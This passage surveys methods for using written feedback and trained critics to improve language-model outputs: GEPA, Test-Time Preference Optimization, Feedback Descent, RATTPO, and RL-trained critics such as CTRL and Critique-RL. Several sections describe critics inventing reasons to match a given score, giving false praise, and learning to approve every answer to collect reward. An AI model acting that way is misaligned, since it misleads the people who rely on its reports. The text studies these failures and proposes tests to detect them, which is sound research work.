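Suppose 30% of comments are false, and 60% of answers pass after true feedback but only 50% after false feedback. Making every comment true would then raise the pass rate by about three percentage points. If spending the same money on extra attempts would raise it by five, the extra attempts are the better choice. But if only 20% of answers pass after false feedback, making every comment true would raise the pass rate by twelve points, so improving the feedback becomes much more attractive.

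This estimate covers one round and assumes that the critic's real mistakes do as much harm as the false comments in the test. Errors can build up over several rounds, so a designer should also run the full loop with true and false feedback before deciding. False comments will probably do more harm when no reliable score is available to reject bad revisions. If people also read the critiques, as students do, it is worth making them accurate even when the reviser ignores them.

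## Writing feedback from the score

If the reviser does use its feedback, the designer needs to keep that feedback consistent with the score. The link is tightest when a program writes the feedback from the same calculation that produced the score. Few metrics can be broken down clearly enough for this, but a critic can often read the failed tests or marking criteria behind a score. When a reward model returns only a number, the critic has to compare high-scoring and low-scoring answers and guess what made the difference. The more the critic has to guess, the more easily its feedback can match the score and still be wrong.

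### Computing the text from the metric

*Object Aligner* presents a program that writes feedback this way for JSON, a common format for structured data. The program compares a model's output with a correct reference and returns a score from 0 to 1. It pairs the parts of the output with the parts of the reference, scores each pair and takes a weighted average. The designer chooses each part's weight and how strictly to compare it.

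A weighted average makes it easy to find the missing points. If a part has weight $c$ and value $s$, it contributes $cs$ to the score, and fixing it recovers $c(1-s)$. Suppose a model extracts three details about a meeting:

| Part | Weight $c$ | Value $s$ | Contribution $cs$ | Value of the repair $c(1-s)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Attendees | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
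| Room | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| **Total** | **1** | | **0.62** | **0.38** |

The repairs add up to exactly what the score lacks, because the weights add up to 1:

$$\sum c(1-s) = \sum c - \sum cs = 1 - 0.62 = 0.38 .$$

The program lists the most valuable repairs first, so the room comes before the attendees even though the room has less weight. Feedback of this kind can't include praise for the missing room, and it can't be the same for a good answer and a bad one.

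The paper's example is a description of a small organisation that scores 0.77. The program lists five repairs. Three would each add 0.062 to the score: removing "reviews" from the start of an agenda, adding it back after "intro", and correcting a year from 2026 to 2025. Adding a missing intern would add 0.042, and restoring the last letter of "closing" would add 0.003. Together, the five repairs account for the missing 0.23.

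The individual values can be misleading because they are calculated as if the pairing of parts stays fixed. If the reviser only removes the misplaced "reviews", the score rises by about 0.041 rather than 0.062, since the agenda's length affects how much each item counts. Adding "reviews" in the right place then raises it by another 0.083. Together, the two repairs raise the score by roughly the amount listed, but an evaluator who tried only one might conclude that the feedback was inaccurate.

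#### What the repairs add to the number

The paper tested the repairs with GEPA, the prompt-improving method described earlier. A Gemma model with 26 billion parameters did the tasks, and GPT-5 rewrote its prompt. In some runs the metric returned only the score, and in others it also returned the five most valuable repairs. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Task | Score only | Score and repairs |
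|---|---|---|
| Extracting information from scientific abstracts (SciERC) | 0.283 | 0.451 |
| Extracting records that use secret codes | 0.622 | 0.963 |
| Turning biomedical sentences into graphs | 0.391 | 0.468 |
| Extracting relations from biomedical abstracts (BioRED) | 0.299 | 0.317 |
| Planning a trip | 0.874 | 0.878 |
| Putting the sentences of a story in order | 0.867 | 0.868 |

The task with secret codes had the largest gain. The correct output for a mention of an engineer might be "T07", and the model never sees the list of codes. A repair can supply the code, which a score can't do. On the two ordering tasks at the bottom of the table, the repairs made no real difference. The gain also depended on the model. On BioRED, a smaller Gemma model went from 0.260 to 0.411, a much larger gain than the bigger model's.

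On SciERC, a single repair brought most of the benefit, while the harder tasks kept improving with five or ten. Adding the whole correct answer to the feedback did about as well as five repairs on most tasks, but the results could vary much more between runs. The paper concludes that the gains came from well-chosen corrections rather than leaked answers. But each repair contains a piece of the correct answer, so the comparison shows that the full answer adds little to a short list of its most important pieces.

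#### Limits of computed feedback

The program needs a correct reference. This works when improving a prompt on examples with known answers, but a loop that revises a new answer usually has no reference. If it had one, the repairs would reveal the answer.

Computed feedback also repeats the metric's mistakes. One of the paper's tests changed only the arbitrary identification numbers in correct records. A simpler version of the metric, which compared those numbers literally, gave these records an average score of 0.738, so a reviser following its repair list would change correct work. Another version ignored order, so its feedback could not include repairs to order. On a sorting task, prompts that GEPA optimised with this version scored 0.387 on the order-sensitive metric, compared with 0.871 for prompts optimised with the order-sensitive metric.

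A repair list also can't identify a common cause. If each of the date function's ten tests has a weight of 0.1, a program can list eight failed tests worth 0.1 each, but a person or model has to read the code to find that a single text comparison causes all eight failures.

### Giving the critic the evidence behind the score

A critic that reads the code can locate a bug much more easily from the details of a failed test than from a count of failures. For example, suppose a failed test shows that the function received 10/01/2024 and 09/10/2025 and returned the first as the later date. Putting 2024 after 2025 suggests that the bug is in the date comparison rather than the loop.

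GEPA applies this idea to prompts. It works as follows.

1. The program runs the current prompt on a few training examples and records what the model does.
2. The metric returns a score and some text about each result.
3. A second model, called the reflector, reads the records and the text and rewrites the prompt.
4. The program tries the new prompt on the small batch and, if it does well, on a separate validation set.
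5. It keeps any prompt that does best on at least one validation example, and chooses from these prompts in later rounds.

Keeping several prompts preserves a version that handles an unusual case well even if its average score is lower. The designer decides what text the metric returns in step 2, so the quality of that evidence depends on the designer as much as on GEPA.

*Feedback Descent* reprints results from the GEPA paper. With Qwen3-8B, GEPA raised the score from 42.3 to 62.3 on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, and from 35.3 to 52.3 on HoVer, which requires checking claims. It gained less than two points on IFBench, which tests instruction following. MIPROv2, which chooses instructions and examples by their scores, reached 55.3 on HotpotQA and 47.3 on HoVer. GEPA and MIPROv2 also search differently, so GEPA's use of written feedback may not explain the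 whole difference.

#### Medical notes

*Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) used GEPA on a task where the model had to decide whether a note contained an error. Each note was either correct or contained one wrong sentence. The feedback stated whether the model's decision was right and, if the note contained an error, gave the wrong sentence and its correction.

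One short training note reports high activity of a particular enzyme and concludes that the patient has homocystinuria, but the correct diagnosis is gout. The reflector can compare the incorrect sentence with its correction, work out which piece of medical knowledge the model lacked, and add it to the prompt. A score of 0 would show only that the model had missed something.

| Model | Accuracy with the benchmark's prompt | Accuracy after GEPA |
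|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.9% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.8% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.6% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.4% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.3% | 51.4% |

Two doctors had scored 79.6% and 71.6% on the same benchmark. GPT-5's accuracy also rose on real hospital notes with added errors, from 57.6% to 72.9%, even though the training notes came from exam questions. The two smallest models gained nothing, perhaps because they couldn't apply the advice in the new prompts.

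These figures compare GEPA with a fixed prompt, so they show the value of the whole procedure, not of the written feedback alone. Myles and colleagues also call a missed error a false positive, although the usual term is false negative. The slip is harmless in the paper, but in a feedback template it would lead the reflector to conclude, every time the model missed an error, that the model had been too strict when it had been too lenient. Designers should therefore test their templates on a few known cases.

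#### Screening research papers

*A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (Susnjak, 2026) applies GEPA to systematic reviews, in which researchers gather all the studies on a question. The model reads each paper's title and abstract and decides whether to include the paper. The worked example is a review of software that predicts programming defects.

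The protocol fixes the reviewers' criteria for including a paper and the permitted outputs, and lets GEPA change only the instructions for applying them. Otherwise, the reflector might improve the score on the labelled examples by loosening a criterion. The model also lists brief checks that connect each decision to the criteria. Feedback on a wrongly excluded paper could then name the criterion the model misapplied, for example by pointing out that the study does predict defects and report an evaluation.

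The metric has to weigh wrongly excluded papers against wrongly included ones, and the feedback should weigh them the same way. If the score penalises wrong exclusions more heavily but the feedback treats both errors alike, the reflector may fix the error that affects the score less. Susnjak recommends saving the criteria, metric, settings and logs along with the final prompt, which would let an auditor trace a strange instruction back to the feedback that led to it.

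#### GEPA without the evidence

The comparison in *Object Aligner* is the most direct evidence that GEPA needs more than a score. *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2025) also supports this. It used GEPA to improve prompts for an image generator, with only the scores to indicate what the reward favoured. On three of four rewards, GEPA did slightly worse than having a model paraphrase the prompt many times and keeping the best version. The task may not have suited GEPA, which was designed to improve prompts that handle many inputs, but the result suggests that much of its usual advantage comes from the evidence it reads alongside the score.

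### Explaining why one answer beat another

A reward model typically provides no failed tests or marking criteria, but it can score several answers to the same question. A critic can then compare the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one.

*Test-Time Preference Optimization* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds a refinement loop on this comparison. Li, Hu and colleagues are a different group from the Li and colleagues who developed EnGRICH.

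1. The model writes five answers, and a reward model scores them.
2. The program labels the highest-scoring answer "chosen" and the lowest-scoring one "rejected".
3. The model reads both answers and explains why one was chosen and the other rejected.
4. It turns this explanation into suggestions for improving the chosen answer.
5. It follows the suggestions to write five new answers, which the reward model scores and the program adds to the pool.

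The loop then repeats from step 2 with the best and worst answers in the whole pool. In the main tests, it ran for two rounds and output the highest-scoring answer.

For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model without preference training, the method raised the win rate on Arena-Hard from 44.1% to 69.7% and accuracy on the MATH-500 problems from 61.8% to 71.2%. The standard Llama model of the same size, which has preference training, scored 59.0% and 66.4%.

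Extra attempts don't explain all of this. The loop generated 15 answers per question, but a GPT-4 judge preferred its final answer to the best of 30 independent answers 65.2% of the time, and to the best of 60 independent answers 57.5% of the time. Showing the critic the rejected answer also helped. When the critic saw only the best answer, the loop still improved the untrained model, but by less from the second round onwards. It did little for models that already had preference training.

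The method failed with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose average reward fell from round to round. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model being worse at interpreting and following written instructions. The loop returns the best answer it has seen, so the final score couldn't fall below the starting one, but the later rounds were mostly wasted.

#### The reward model picks the pair, and the critic guesses the reason

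The critic's prompt in this loop contains the question, the two answers and their labels, but no description of what the reward model favours. In four of the paper's examples (on robotics courses, finding water in a desert, animation software and a spaghetti hoax), the critic gives almost the same reason, that the chosen answer is more comprehensive or detailed. This may be true, since the chosen answers are longer and some reward models favour length. But a critic could write the same thing about almost any longer answer.

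One of these explanations is partly false. A user had asked about AI tools for 2D animation. The critic wrote that the rejected answer listed tools "without providing any details about their features or benefits", although that answer describes every tool. It praised the chosen answer for including more software, but that answer mentions no AI features for two of the additions, Pencil2D and Krita. The revised answer kept both and added their prices. In the spaghetti example, the critic wrote that the rejected answer didn't identify the broadcast as an April Fools' hoax, although that answer described "a fake news report on 1 April 1957".

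Despite these mistakes, the revisions may have earned higher rewards, because adding detail often helps. That would show that the advice worked, but not that the critic had identified what led to the reward model's original score.

#### Feedback Descent

*Feedback Descent* also compares two versions, but accumulates the explanations. A language model receives the best version so far and all earlier explanations, then writes a new version. An evaluator compares the two and returns a preference and an explanation. If it prefers the new version, that becomes the best. The program keeps the explanation either way, so even a failed attempt can guide later ones.

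The accumulated comments seem to matter over long runs. On the molecule-design task, Feedback Descent reached an average score of 9.91 after 1,000 steps, compared with 7.89 for TextGrad, a related method that works only from the latest version. REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method built for designing molecules, reached 8.90. *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say*, the researchers' Stanford AI Lab article, reports that Feedback Descent needed 3.8 times fewer binding simulations than REINVENT on average. The experiment with shuffled comments showed that these gains depend on what the comments contain.

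The paper applies the method to drawings, molecules and prompts, and the reasons come from a different place in each.

For drawings, GPT-5-mini compares two images and gives its preference and its reason. It judges each pair in both orders, and the program counts the preference only if the two judgments agree. After five rounds, the drawings were compared with drawings a model had made in one step with the judge's criteria in its prompt. Feedback Descent won between 80% and 100% of comparisons in 19 of 20 combinations of subject and style, and 50% in the other. Swapping the order removes one source of bad preferences, but it doesn't check the reasons.

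For molecules, the score described earlier is binding strength minus a penalty for low drug-likeness:

$$\text{score} = \text{binding strength} - 10\,(1 - \text{drug-likeness}).$$

Stanford AI Lab gives an example with two molecules.

| | Molecule 1 | Molecule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding strength | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| Drug-likeness, from 0 to 1 | 0.824 | 0.714 |
| Penalty | 1.76 | 2.86 |
| **Score** | **5.04** | **4.24** |

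Molecule 1 scores higher even though it binds more weakly. A critic that saw only the ranking might well write that molecule 1 binds better, since strong binding is the main aim. That explanation would match the scores, but it would lead the reviser to keep the features that weaken binding. Showing the critic the score's separate terms prevents this mistake.

The system also supplies computed chemical properties. The article suggests that molecule 1 binds weakly because it lacks a chemical group called a basic amine. Unlike the penalty, this explanation isn't part of the formula, so it could be wrong. A designer can test it by adding the group and rerunning the simulation.

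To compare two prompts, the program sorts the training examples by which prompt answered them correctly. A model acting as critic then guesses what kinds of question favour each prompt, and a statistical test discards guesses that don't match a consistent difference in performance. For instance, the program keeps the claim that one prompt handles questions about dates badly only if the results on such questions support it.

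This version of Feedback Descent did about as well as GEPA. Averaged over four tasks, it scored 62.4 to GEPA's 61.3 with Qwen3-8B, and 66.6 to GEPA's 67.0 with GPT-4.1 mini. The gap was larger on some tasks. With Qwen3-8B it beat GEPA by almost eight points on HoVer, but with GPT-4.1 mini it lost by almost nine on PUPA, a task about protecting private information.

### When the reward model gives no reasons

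The hardest case is a reward that nobody can describe in advance, such as one user's taste in pictures. Kim and colleagues studied this case with their image prompts. Their method, RATTPO, starts by paraphrasing the user's prompt eight times, generating images from each version and scoring them. It then repeats these steps:

1. A language model compares the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring prompts and writes four different guesses about what the reward favours.
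2. The model writes two new prompts for each guess.
3. The reward model scores the resulting images, and the scores inform the next set of guesses.

Each guess is about something to specify, such as the lighting or the camera position, but leaves the details open. The two new prompts can then use different details, and their scores show which works better.

The table compares several kinds of guidance after 160 prompts. ImageReward predicts which images people will prefer, and DSG checks whether an image matches its prompt.

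| Guidance for the rewriting | ImageReward | DSG |
|---|---|---|
| None (the user's original prompt) | 0.813 | 0.475 |
| The best earlier prompts and their scores | 1.144 | 0.619 |
| Critiques written without seeing the score | 1.179 | 0.623 |
| One guess per round | 1.124 | 0.622 |
| Four guesses per round | 1.191 | 0.650 |
| Eight guesses per round | 1.183 | 0.645 |
| A person's description of the reward | 1.184 | 0.649 |

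A single guess did slightly worse on ImageReward than no guess. With one guess, all eight new prompts follow the same idea, so a wrong guess wastes the whole round. With four, a wrong guess wastes only two prompts, and the scores provide evidence about the alternatives. Four guesses did about as well as a description written by someone who knew what the reward measured.

Critiques that ignored the score came close to the best result on ImageReward, but not on DSG. General advice about making a picture attractive may be enough to get a high rating from a model of human preferences, while matching a prompt requires more specific changes. Small differences, such as 1.179 versus 1.191, could be due to chance.

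The guesses were useful, judging by these scores, but could be useful without being right about the reward. In another experiment that addresses this, Kim and colleagues optimised prompts for individual users' tastes, then scored the results with models of other users' tastes. RATTPO raised the intended user's reward by 0.197 and the other users' by 0.021 on average. Without guesses, the same loop raised them by 0.124 and 0.023. If the guesses had just been good general advice, they should have raised the other users' rewards more too. So they seem to capture something about the intended user, although nobody checked whether any single guess was true.

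The critic guessed better when it saw both good and bad prompts, but the reviser wrote better prompts when it saw only good ones. Showing the reviser both kinds lowered the final scores from 1.191 to 1.174 on ImageReward and from 0.650 to 0.632 on DSG. A designer adapting this method to other tasks should therefore try showing bad prompts only to the critic.

### Reasons invented to fit the score

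A critic that is given the score can write feedback to match it without reading the code carefully. If the date function scored 2 out of 10, the critic may write that the loop skips the last entry, because that is a common bug in loops. If the function scored 9, the critic may praise the "simple and efficient" text comparison.

The same risk arises when a judge gives its verdict before its critique, because this order makes the two agree more often whether or not the verdict is right. Stricter instructions help only with the tone. The prompt in ECHO, a training method covered in the next section, requires the critic to follow the official score and bans praise. This stops the critic from flattering a failing function, but it doesn't help it find the fault.

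Showing the critic the score also makes the score-guessing test less informative. It still shows whether the text conveys the score, but it no longer shows whether the critic understood the answer.

#### Giving the critic a false score

To find out how much the critic relies on the number, an evaluator can change the number and leave the answer alone. The critic comments on the same answer with its true score, with a false score and with no score, in separate conversations. For the date function, two critics might respond like this:

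| Score shown | Critic that reads the code | Critic that works backwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (true) | "It compares dates as text." | "The loop skips the last entry." |
| 9 (false) | "It compares dates as text, so 9 seems too high." | "The comparison is simple and reliable." |
| None | "It compares dates as text." | "Clear and well structured." |

The evaluator should compare the factual claims rather than the tone. A critic may reasonably sound more positive about an answer with a high score, especially if it has no reason to distrust the grader. But the score doesn't affect whether a factual claim is true, such as the claim that a loop skips an entry.

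Invented faults are easiest to count when the answers are correct, because every specific fault the critic reports must be false. Suppose an evaluator has 50 programs that people have carefully checked and found correct. The critic reports a nonexistent bug in 4 of them when it is given their true scores, and in 34 when it is given a false score of 2 out of 10. The false score has raised the rate of invented bugs from 8% to 68%. The evaluator can also give the critic false high scores for faulty programs and count how often it stops mentioning the real fault.

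This test measures how easily a score can sway the critic, not how often the critic invents reasons in normal use, when most scores are right. To estimate that, the evaluator can insert one known fault into each of, say, 50 working programs, run the tests to get the true scores, and show them to the critic. If only 30 critiques identify the inserted fault, the other 20 are wrong or too vague, even though all 50 may agree with the score.

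A critic can also pass the false-score test by ignoring scores. That isn't necessarily a problem, but showing the score then brings no benefit. Comparing comments written with the true score to comments written with no score will reveal this.

If the critic is given other evidence, such as failed tests, the evaluator should run the false-score test with and without that evidence. A critic that invents bugs when given only a false score may reject that score when the test results contradict it. This would be a good reason to always supply the results.

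#### Swapping the labels and testing the reason

For a critic that explains preferences, swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels is equivalent to giving it a false score. A critic that praised the longer list of animation software for its detail might then praise the shorter one for being concise. Some change is reasonable, since both answers have strengths. But if the critic explains the false preference as confidently as the true one, its explanations are poor evidence of what the reward model values.

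The most direct way to check the feedback is to change only the feature it cites and score the answer again. For example, if the feedback attributes the chosen answer's win to a longer list of software, the evaluator can remove the extra entries. If the reward barely changes, the explanation is probably wrong. Any edit can affect the score, so the evaluator should also make an unrelated edit of similar size and compare the two results.

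The same check works on code. Repairing the date function's supposedly faulty loop leaves eight tests failing, while repairing the comparison makes them pass. A failed repair doesn't always disprove a reason, though, because a program with two faults may keep failing a test until someone fixes both.

Designers can also discourage the critic from inventing reasons for the score. The prompt can require it to support each reason with a failed test or a quoted line, and to say when it can't explain the score. Designers can also have the critic list faults before it sees the score, then ask which of them could account for the score. If none could, the critic should say so, and the program can send the reviser the raw evidence instead of an explanation. None of the experiments described here tested listing faults first, so designers should compare it with showing the score from the start.

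## Training a critic against the score

Acting on a critique and scoring the result shows whether the critique helped. A designer can use that score as a reward to train the critic to write critiques that raise it. Unlike training a judge on human reasons, this doesn't require people to write any.

### The basic scheme

Each training step has four parts.

1. The critic reads an answer and writes several critiques of it.
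2. The reviser rewrites the answer once for each critique.
3. The target metric scores every revision.
4. Training makes the critiques that led to higher scores more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the critic writes four comments on the date function. Two explain that the function compares dates as text, one claims that the loop stops early, and one is "Clear and well structured". Given either of the first two, the reviser fixes the comparison and the function passes all ten tests. The revisions based on the other two comments still fail eight tests. If the reward is 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, GRPO gives each accurate comment an advantage of +1 and each of the others −1.

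All four comments concern the same answer and go to the same reviser, so any difference in reward comes from either the comments or chance. Sometimes the reviser will fix the comparison despite a false comment about the loop, and training will reinforce that comment. Over many groups, training should still favor accurate comments because they lead to working code more often.

*RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) introduced this scheme. Its critic had 770 million parameters, and its reviser was GPT-3, which is more than 200 times larger and whose weights stayed fixed. The critic first learned to imitate example critiques. It was then rewarded according to how closely GPT-3's revision matched a reference answer.

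In one task, putting lists of words in alphabetical order, GPT-3 sorted 63.7% of the lists correctly at the first attempt. Feedback from a critic that had only imitated examples lowered this to 38.9%, probably because the examples described artificial errors rather than the ones GPT-3 made. Training the critic with reinforcement learning raised the figure to 66.1%, but the fixed message "Improve the answer." reached 65.9%, a difference of two lists in a test of 1,000. With correct feedback GPT-3 reached 75.9%, so it could have made use of better critiques.

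### Why rewarding the revision isn't enough

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tried three rewards with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics problems. Let $r(y)$ be 1 if the first answer $y$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $y'$ be the revision. The rewards for revision, gain and correction are

$$r_{\text{revision}} = r(y'), \qquad r_{\text{gain}} = r(y') - r(y),$$

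$$r_{\text{correction}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ is wrong and } y' \text{ is right} \\ 0.2 & \text{if both are right} \\ 0 & \text{if } y' \text{ is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

A critic can earn the first reward without finding anything. Suppose the date function already compares real dates and passes every test. If the critic writes "This is correct, leave it as it is" and the reviser makes no changes, the critic earns the full reward of 1, even if it never read the code.

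Whether this habit raises the critic's reward depends on how many answers are already right. Suppose 75% are right, and the reviser leaves an answer unchanged when the critic approves it. When the critic objects, the reviser fixes 30% of wrong answers and makes 15% of right ones wrong. With these invented figures, three critics would receive the following average rewards.

| Critic | Revision | Gain | Correction |
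|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every answer | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Objects to every answer | 0.71 | −0.04 | 0.20 |
| Objects to 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

For the second critic, the revision reward is $0.75 \times 0.85 + 0.25 \times 0.30 \approx 0.71$. The first two rewards are higher for a critic that approves everything than for one that objects to everything, while the correction reward is higher for the one that objects. All three are highest for the critic that can tell right answers from wrong ones. But judging answers is harder to learn than always approving or always objecting, and training may produce a critic that does one of those instead.

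The revision and gain rewards also have the same effect when training compares critiques of a single answer, because subtracting the first answer's score lowers every reward in the group equally. The correction reward differs because the penalty for spoiling a right answer is only 0.2, while the reward for fixing a wrong one is 1. GRPO cancels this weighting because it divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation.

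The experiment produced both habits. With the revision and gain rewards, the critic became too cautious. The reviser made fewer right answers wrong but got little better at fixing wrong ones. With the correction reward, the reviser fixed more wrong answers but kept making right ones wrong. Each reward made the critic better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

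#### Training the verdict first

Xi and colleagues' remedy has two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the first answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. There is no revision, so the critic can't be paid for the reviser's work. In the second, the reward is

$$r(y') + 0.2\, r_{\text{verdict}},$$

minus a penalty for moving too far from the critic that came out of the first stage. A critic that condemns the faulty date function now earns 0.2 even if the reviser can't repair it, and one that wrongly approves it earns nothing.

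The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three sets of mathematics problems. For comparison, it includes CTRL, a method that rewards the critic only for the revision. Xie, Chen and colleagues developed CTRL for programming (*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, 2025), and Xi and colleagues applied it to mathematics. The verdict figures in the first row are what a critic would get by always giving the more common verdict.

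| Critic | MATH: answers right | Verdicts right | GSM8K: answers right | Verdicts right | AQuA: answers right | Verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 54.3% | 75.7% | 75.7% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Imitates examples | 51.8% | 67.6% | 78.8% | 79.4% | 59.5% | 68.7% |
| CTRL | 53.9% | 71.4% | 81.4% | 83.4% | 65.0% | 71.7% |
| Two stages | 58.4% | 85.2% | 87.7% | 90.4% | 65.8% | 78.1% |

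On GSM8K, 79.4% of the verdicts from the critic that imitates examples were correct, only slightly better than the 75.7% it would have scored by calling every answer right. The two-stage critic clearly did better. Its advantage over CTRL in final answers averages 3.9 points, and on AQuA it is about two questions. The paper's headline gain of 9.02 points is larger because it compares the two-stage critic with having no critic.

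The verdict reward seems to matter more than the order of the stages. On MATH, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 48.6% answer accuracy with the full method and 47.6% without the first stage. Removing both the verdict reward and the penalty from the second stage lowered answer accuracy to 47.3% and the share of correct verdicts from 82.8% to 77.7%. Repeating both stages raised answer accuracy to 51.0%.

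These results depend on a reviser that the team had trained to follow critiques faithfully, so a reviser that often ignores feedback might benefit less. The verdict reward also depends on having a correct final answer to check against, which essays and research reports don't have.

### Learning from test results

CTRL trains a critic by reinforcement learning, rewarding a critique with 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise. To give the critic a reasonable start, Xie and colleagues first had a model write critiques with hints from running the code, then trained the critic to write similar critiques without the hints. If a program partly worked, the hint contained the error message and details of the failed test, and if it failed completely, the hint suggested starting again.

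The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems. The critic and reviser were both versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The last two columns give the share of all programs that went from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

| Critic | Programs that pass | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | | |
| Untrained | 8.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| After imitation | 8.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
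| After reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| After reinforcement learning, five rounds | 16.2% | 9.2% | 0.9% |

After imitation training alone, the critic's feedback led the reviser to break more than a third of the programs that had been correct. Reinforcement learning cut this to about a tenth and increased the number of repairs.

The critic's verdicts improved mostly during imitation. Their macro-F1 was 61.2 before training, 68.6 after imitation and 69.1 after reinforcement learning. This fits Xi and colleagues' finding that a reward for revisions does little to improve verdicts. CTRL still avoided excessive caution, perhaps because so few programs were correct at the start. If only 8% of first attempts pass, a critic that approves everything gets an average reward of 0.08.

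The trained critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger reviser. When GPT-4o wrote and revised programs using the critic's feedback, its pass rate on CodeContests rose from 20.6% to 25.5% after five rounds. When it criticised its own work, the rate was still 20.6% after five rounds. But on LiveCodeBench, another programming test, GPT-4o did slightly worse after one critique from the trained critic (33.4%) than after one from the untrained Qwen model (35.4%). A critic trained with one reviser therefore needs testing again with another.

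### Rewards for work without a right answer

For writing and research reports, a judge model usually has to supply the score. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of doing this. They are a different group from the Kim and colleagues who developed RATTPO.

- The critique-quality reward comes from a judge that rates the critique without considering any revision.
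- The outcome-gain reward comes from a judge that compares the first text with the revision.
- The joint reward, called TAIScore, comes from a judge that sees the task, both texts and the critique.

The TAIScore judge first rates whether the critique is valid, whether the reviser followed it, whether the criticised part improved, and whether both critique and revision stayed faithful to the task. It then gives a final score from 1 to 10. Training uses only this final score. This procedure is meant to keep the critic from getting credit when the reviser improves the text for unrelated reasons.

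The reason for judging all three together came from an earlier experiment. A larger critic wrote critiques that a judge rated more highly, but the revisions improved little on average. Using a larger reviser with the same critiques improved the revisions much more. A critique can therefore be rated highly and still be too difficult for the reviser to carry out.

The next table shows how much one revision improved texts by Qwen3-8B on WritingBench, where the first drafts averaged 72.33 points.

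| Feedback | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| None, only a second attempt | 0.97 |
| A generic critique | 1.01 |
| The TAIScore critic's comment on another text | 0.55 |
| An untrained critic with 120 billion parameters | 1.49 |
| A critic trained for critique quality | 1.90 |
| A critic trained for outcome gain | 2.11 |
| A critic trained with TAIScore | 2.78 |

The trained critics have 8 billion parameters, so training mattered more than size here. The comments also had to match the text. Comments written for a different text did worse than no comments. About a third of the 2.78-point gain would have come from a second attempt anyway.

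The advantage shrank when Kim and colleagues used the revisions to train the writing model itself. The writer scored 75.96 with revisions from the TAIScore critic, 75.63 with those from the outcome-gain critic and 75.18 with those from the critique-quality critic. The reported variation comes from repeated writing by the same trained models, so it doesn't show how much the results would change if the team repeated the training.

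People compared some of the texts blind. On 35 prompts, they preferred the TAIScore writer to the one trained with the large untrained critic. They preferred the other writer on 7 and declared a tie on 7. This is good evidence that training the critic helped. The human comparison didn't include the outcome-gain reward, so the evidence that the joint reward beats the simpler one comes only from automatic scores.

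When Claude Opus 4.8 rescored 800 examples, it picked the same best critique as the original judge for 89.5% of prompts. So the reward isn't specific to one model, although the two models could share a bias.

### Training the critic and reviser as a pair

The reviser can learn too. After some training in handling dates, it may be able to use a comment such as "Parse the strings first" that it couldn't use before. The best critique therefore depends on what the reviser will learn from it. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (Singh, Sredharan and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a two-level problem.

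Let $\phi$ stand for the critic's parameters and $\theta$ for the reviser's, and let $J(\phi,\theta)$ be the average reward of the revised answer. At the lower level, the reviser adapts as well as it can to a given critic:

$$\theta^*(\phi) = \arg\max_{\theta} J(\phi,\theta).$$

At the upper level, the critic looks for the parameters that give the best result after the reviser has adapted:

$$\max_{\phi} J(\phi, \theta^*(\phi)).$$

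Finding $\theta^*$ exactly would mean training the reviser to completion for every small change to the critic. Singh and colleagues replace the requirement with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for falling short of it. If $z$ is the critique, $x$ the question, $y_0$ the first answer and $R$ the reward for the revision, the critic's update follows

$$(1+\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[R\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(z \mid x,y_0)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta^*}\big[R\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(z \mid x,y_0)\big].$$

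The first term reinforces critiques that lead the current reviser to a correct answer. The second term subtracts part of the same quantity, computed with a fully adapted reviser. Once the current reviser has adapted, the two terms combine into the update from the basic scheme.

Both levels maximise the same reward, so solving the two-level problem exactly would be equivalent to optimising the two models jointly. The two-level form can change the path training takes, but not its goal. The reviser's update rewards a first answer only for the revision it leads to, so nothing directly encourages the model to get that first answer right.

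The paper's results are good evidence for training the critic. On MATH-500, a small untrained model solved 26.2% of problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 36.6%, adding feedback from an untrained critic raised it to 39.6%, and training both models raised it to 46.6%. Feedback helps partly because a critique can lead to a correct revision where every first attempt failed, which gives training something to reinforce. On a programming task, GRPO received no signal from 74% of its groups.

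With 3-billion-parameter models, the method reached 51.4% on MATH, compared with 45.2% for SCoRe, which trains a model to correct itself. These comparisons show that a trained critic is useful, but they don't separate the effect of the two-level update from the effect of training both models.

### Starting from known scores

A designer who already has reliable scores can train a critic without a reviser. Zhuang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *MuseCritic* for complete songs with vocals. Music experts had rated each song from 1 to 5 on coherence, memorability, vocal phrasing, structure and musicality.

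1. Gemini 3 Pro listened to each song, saw the experts' ratings and wrote a comment on each quality. The comments had to be as positive or negative as the ratings but couldn't contain the numbers.
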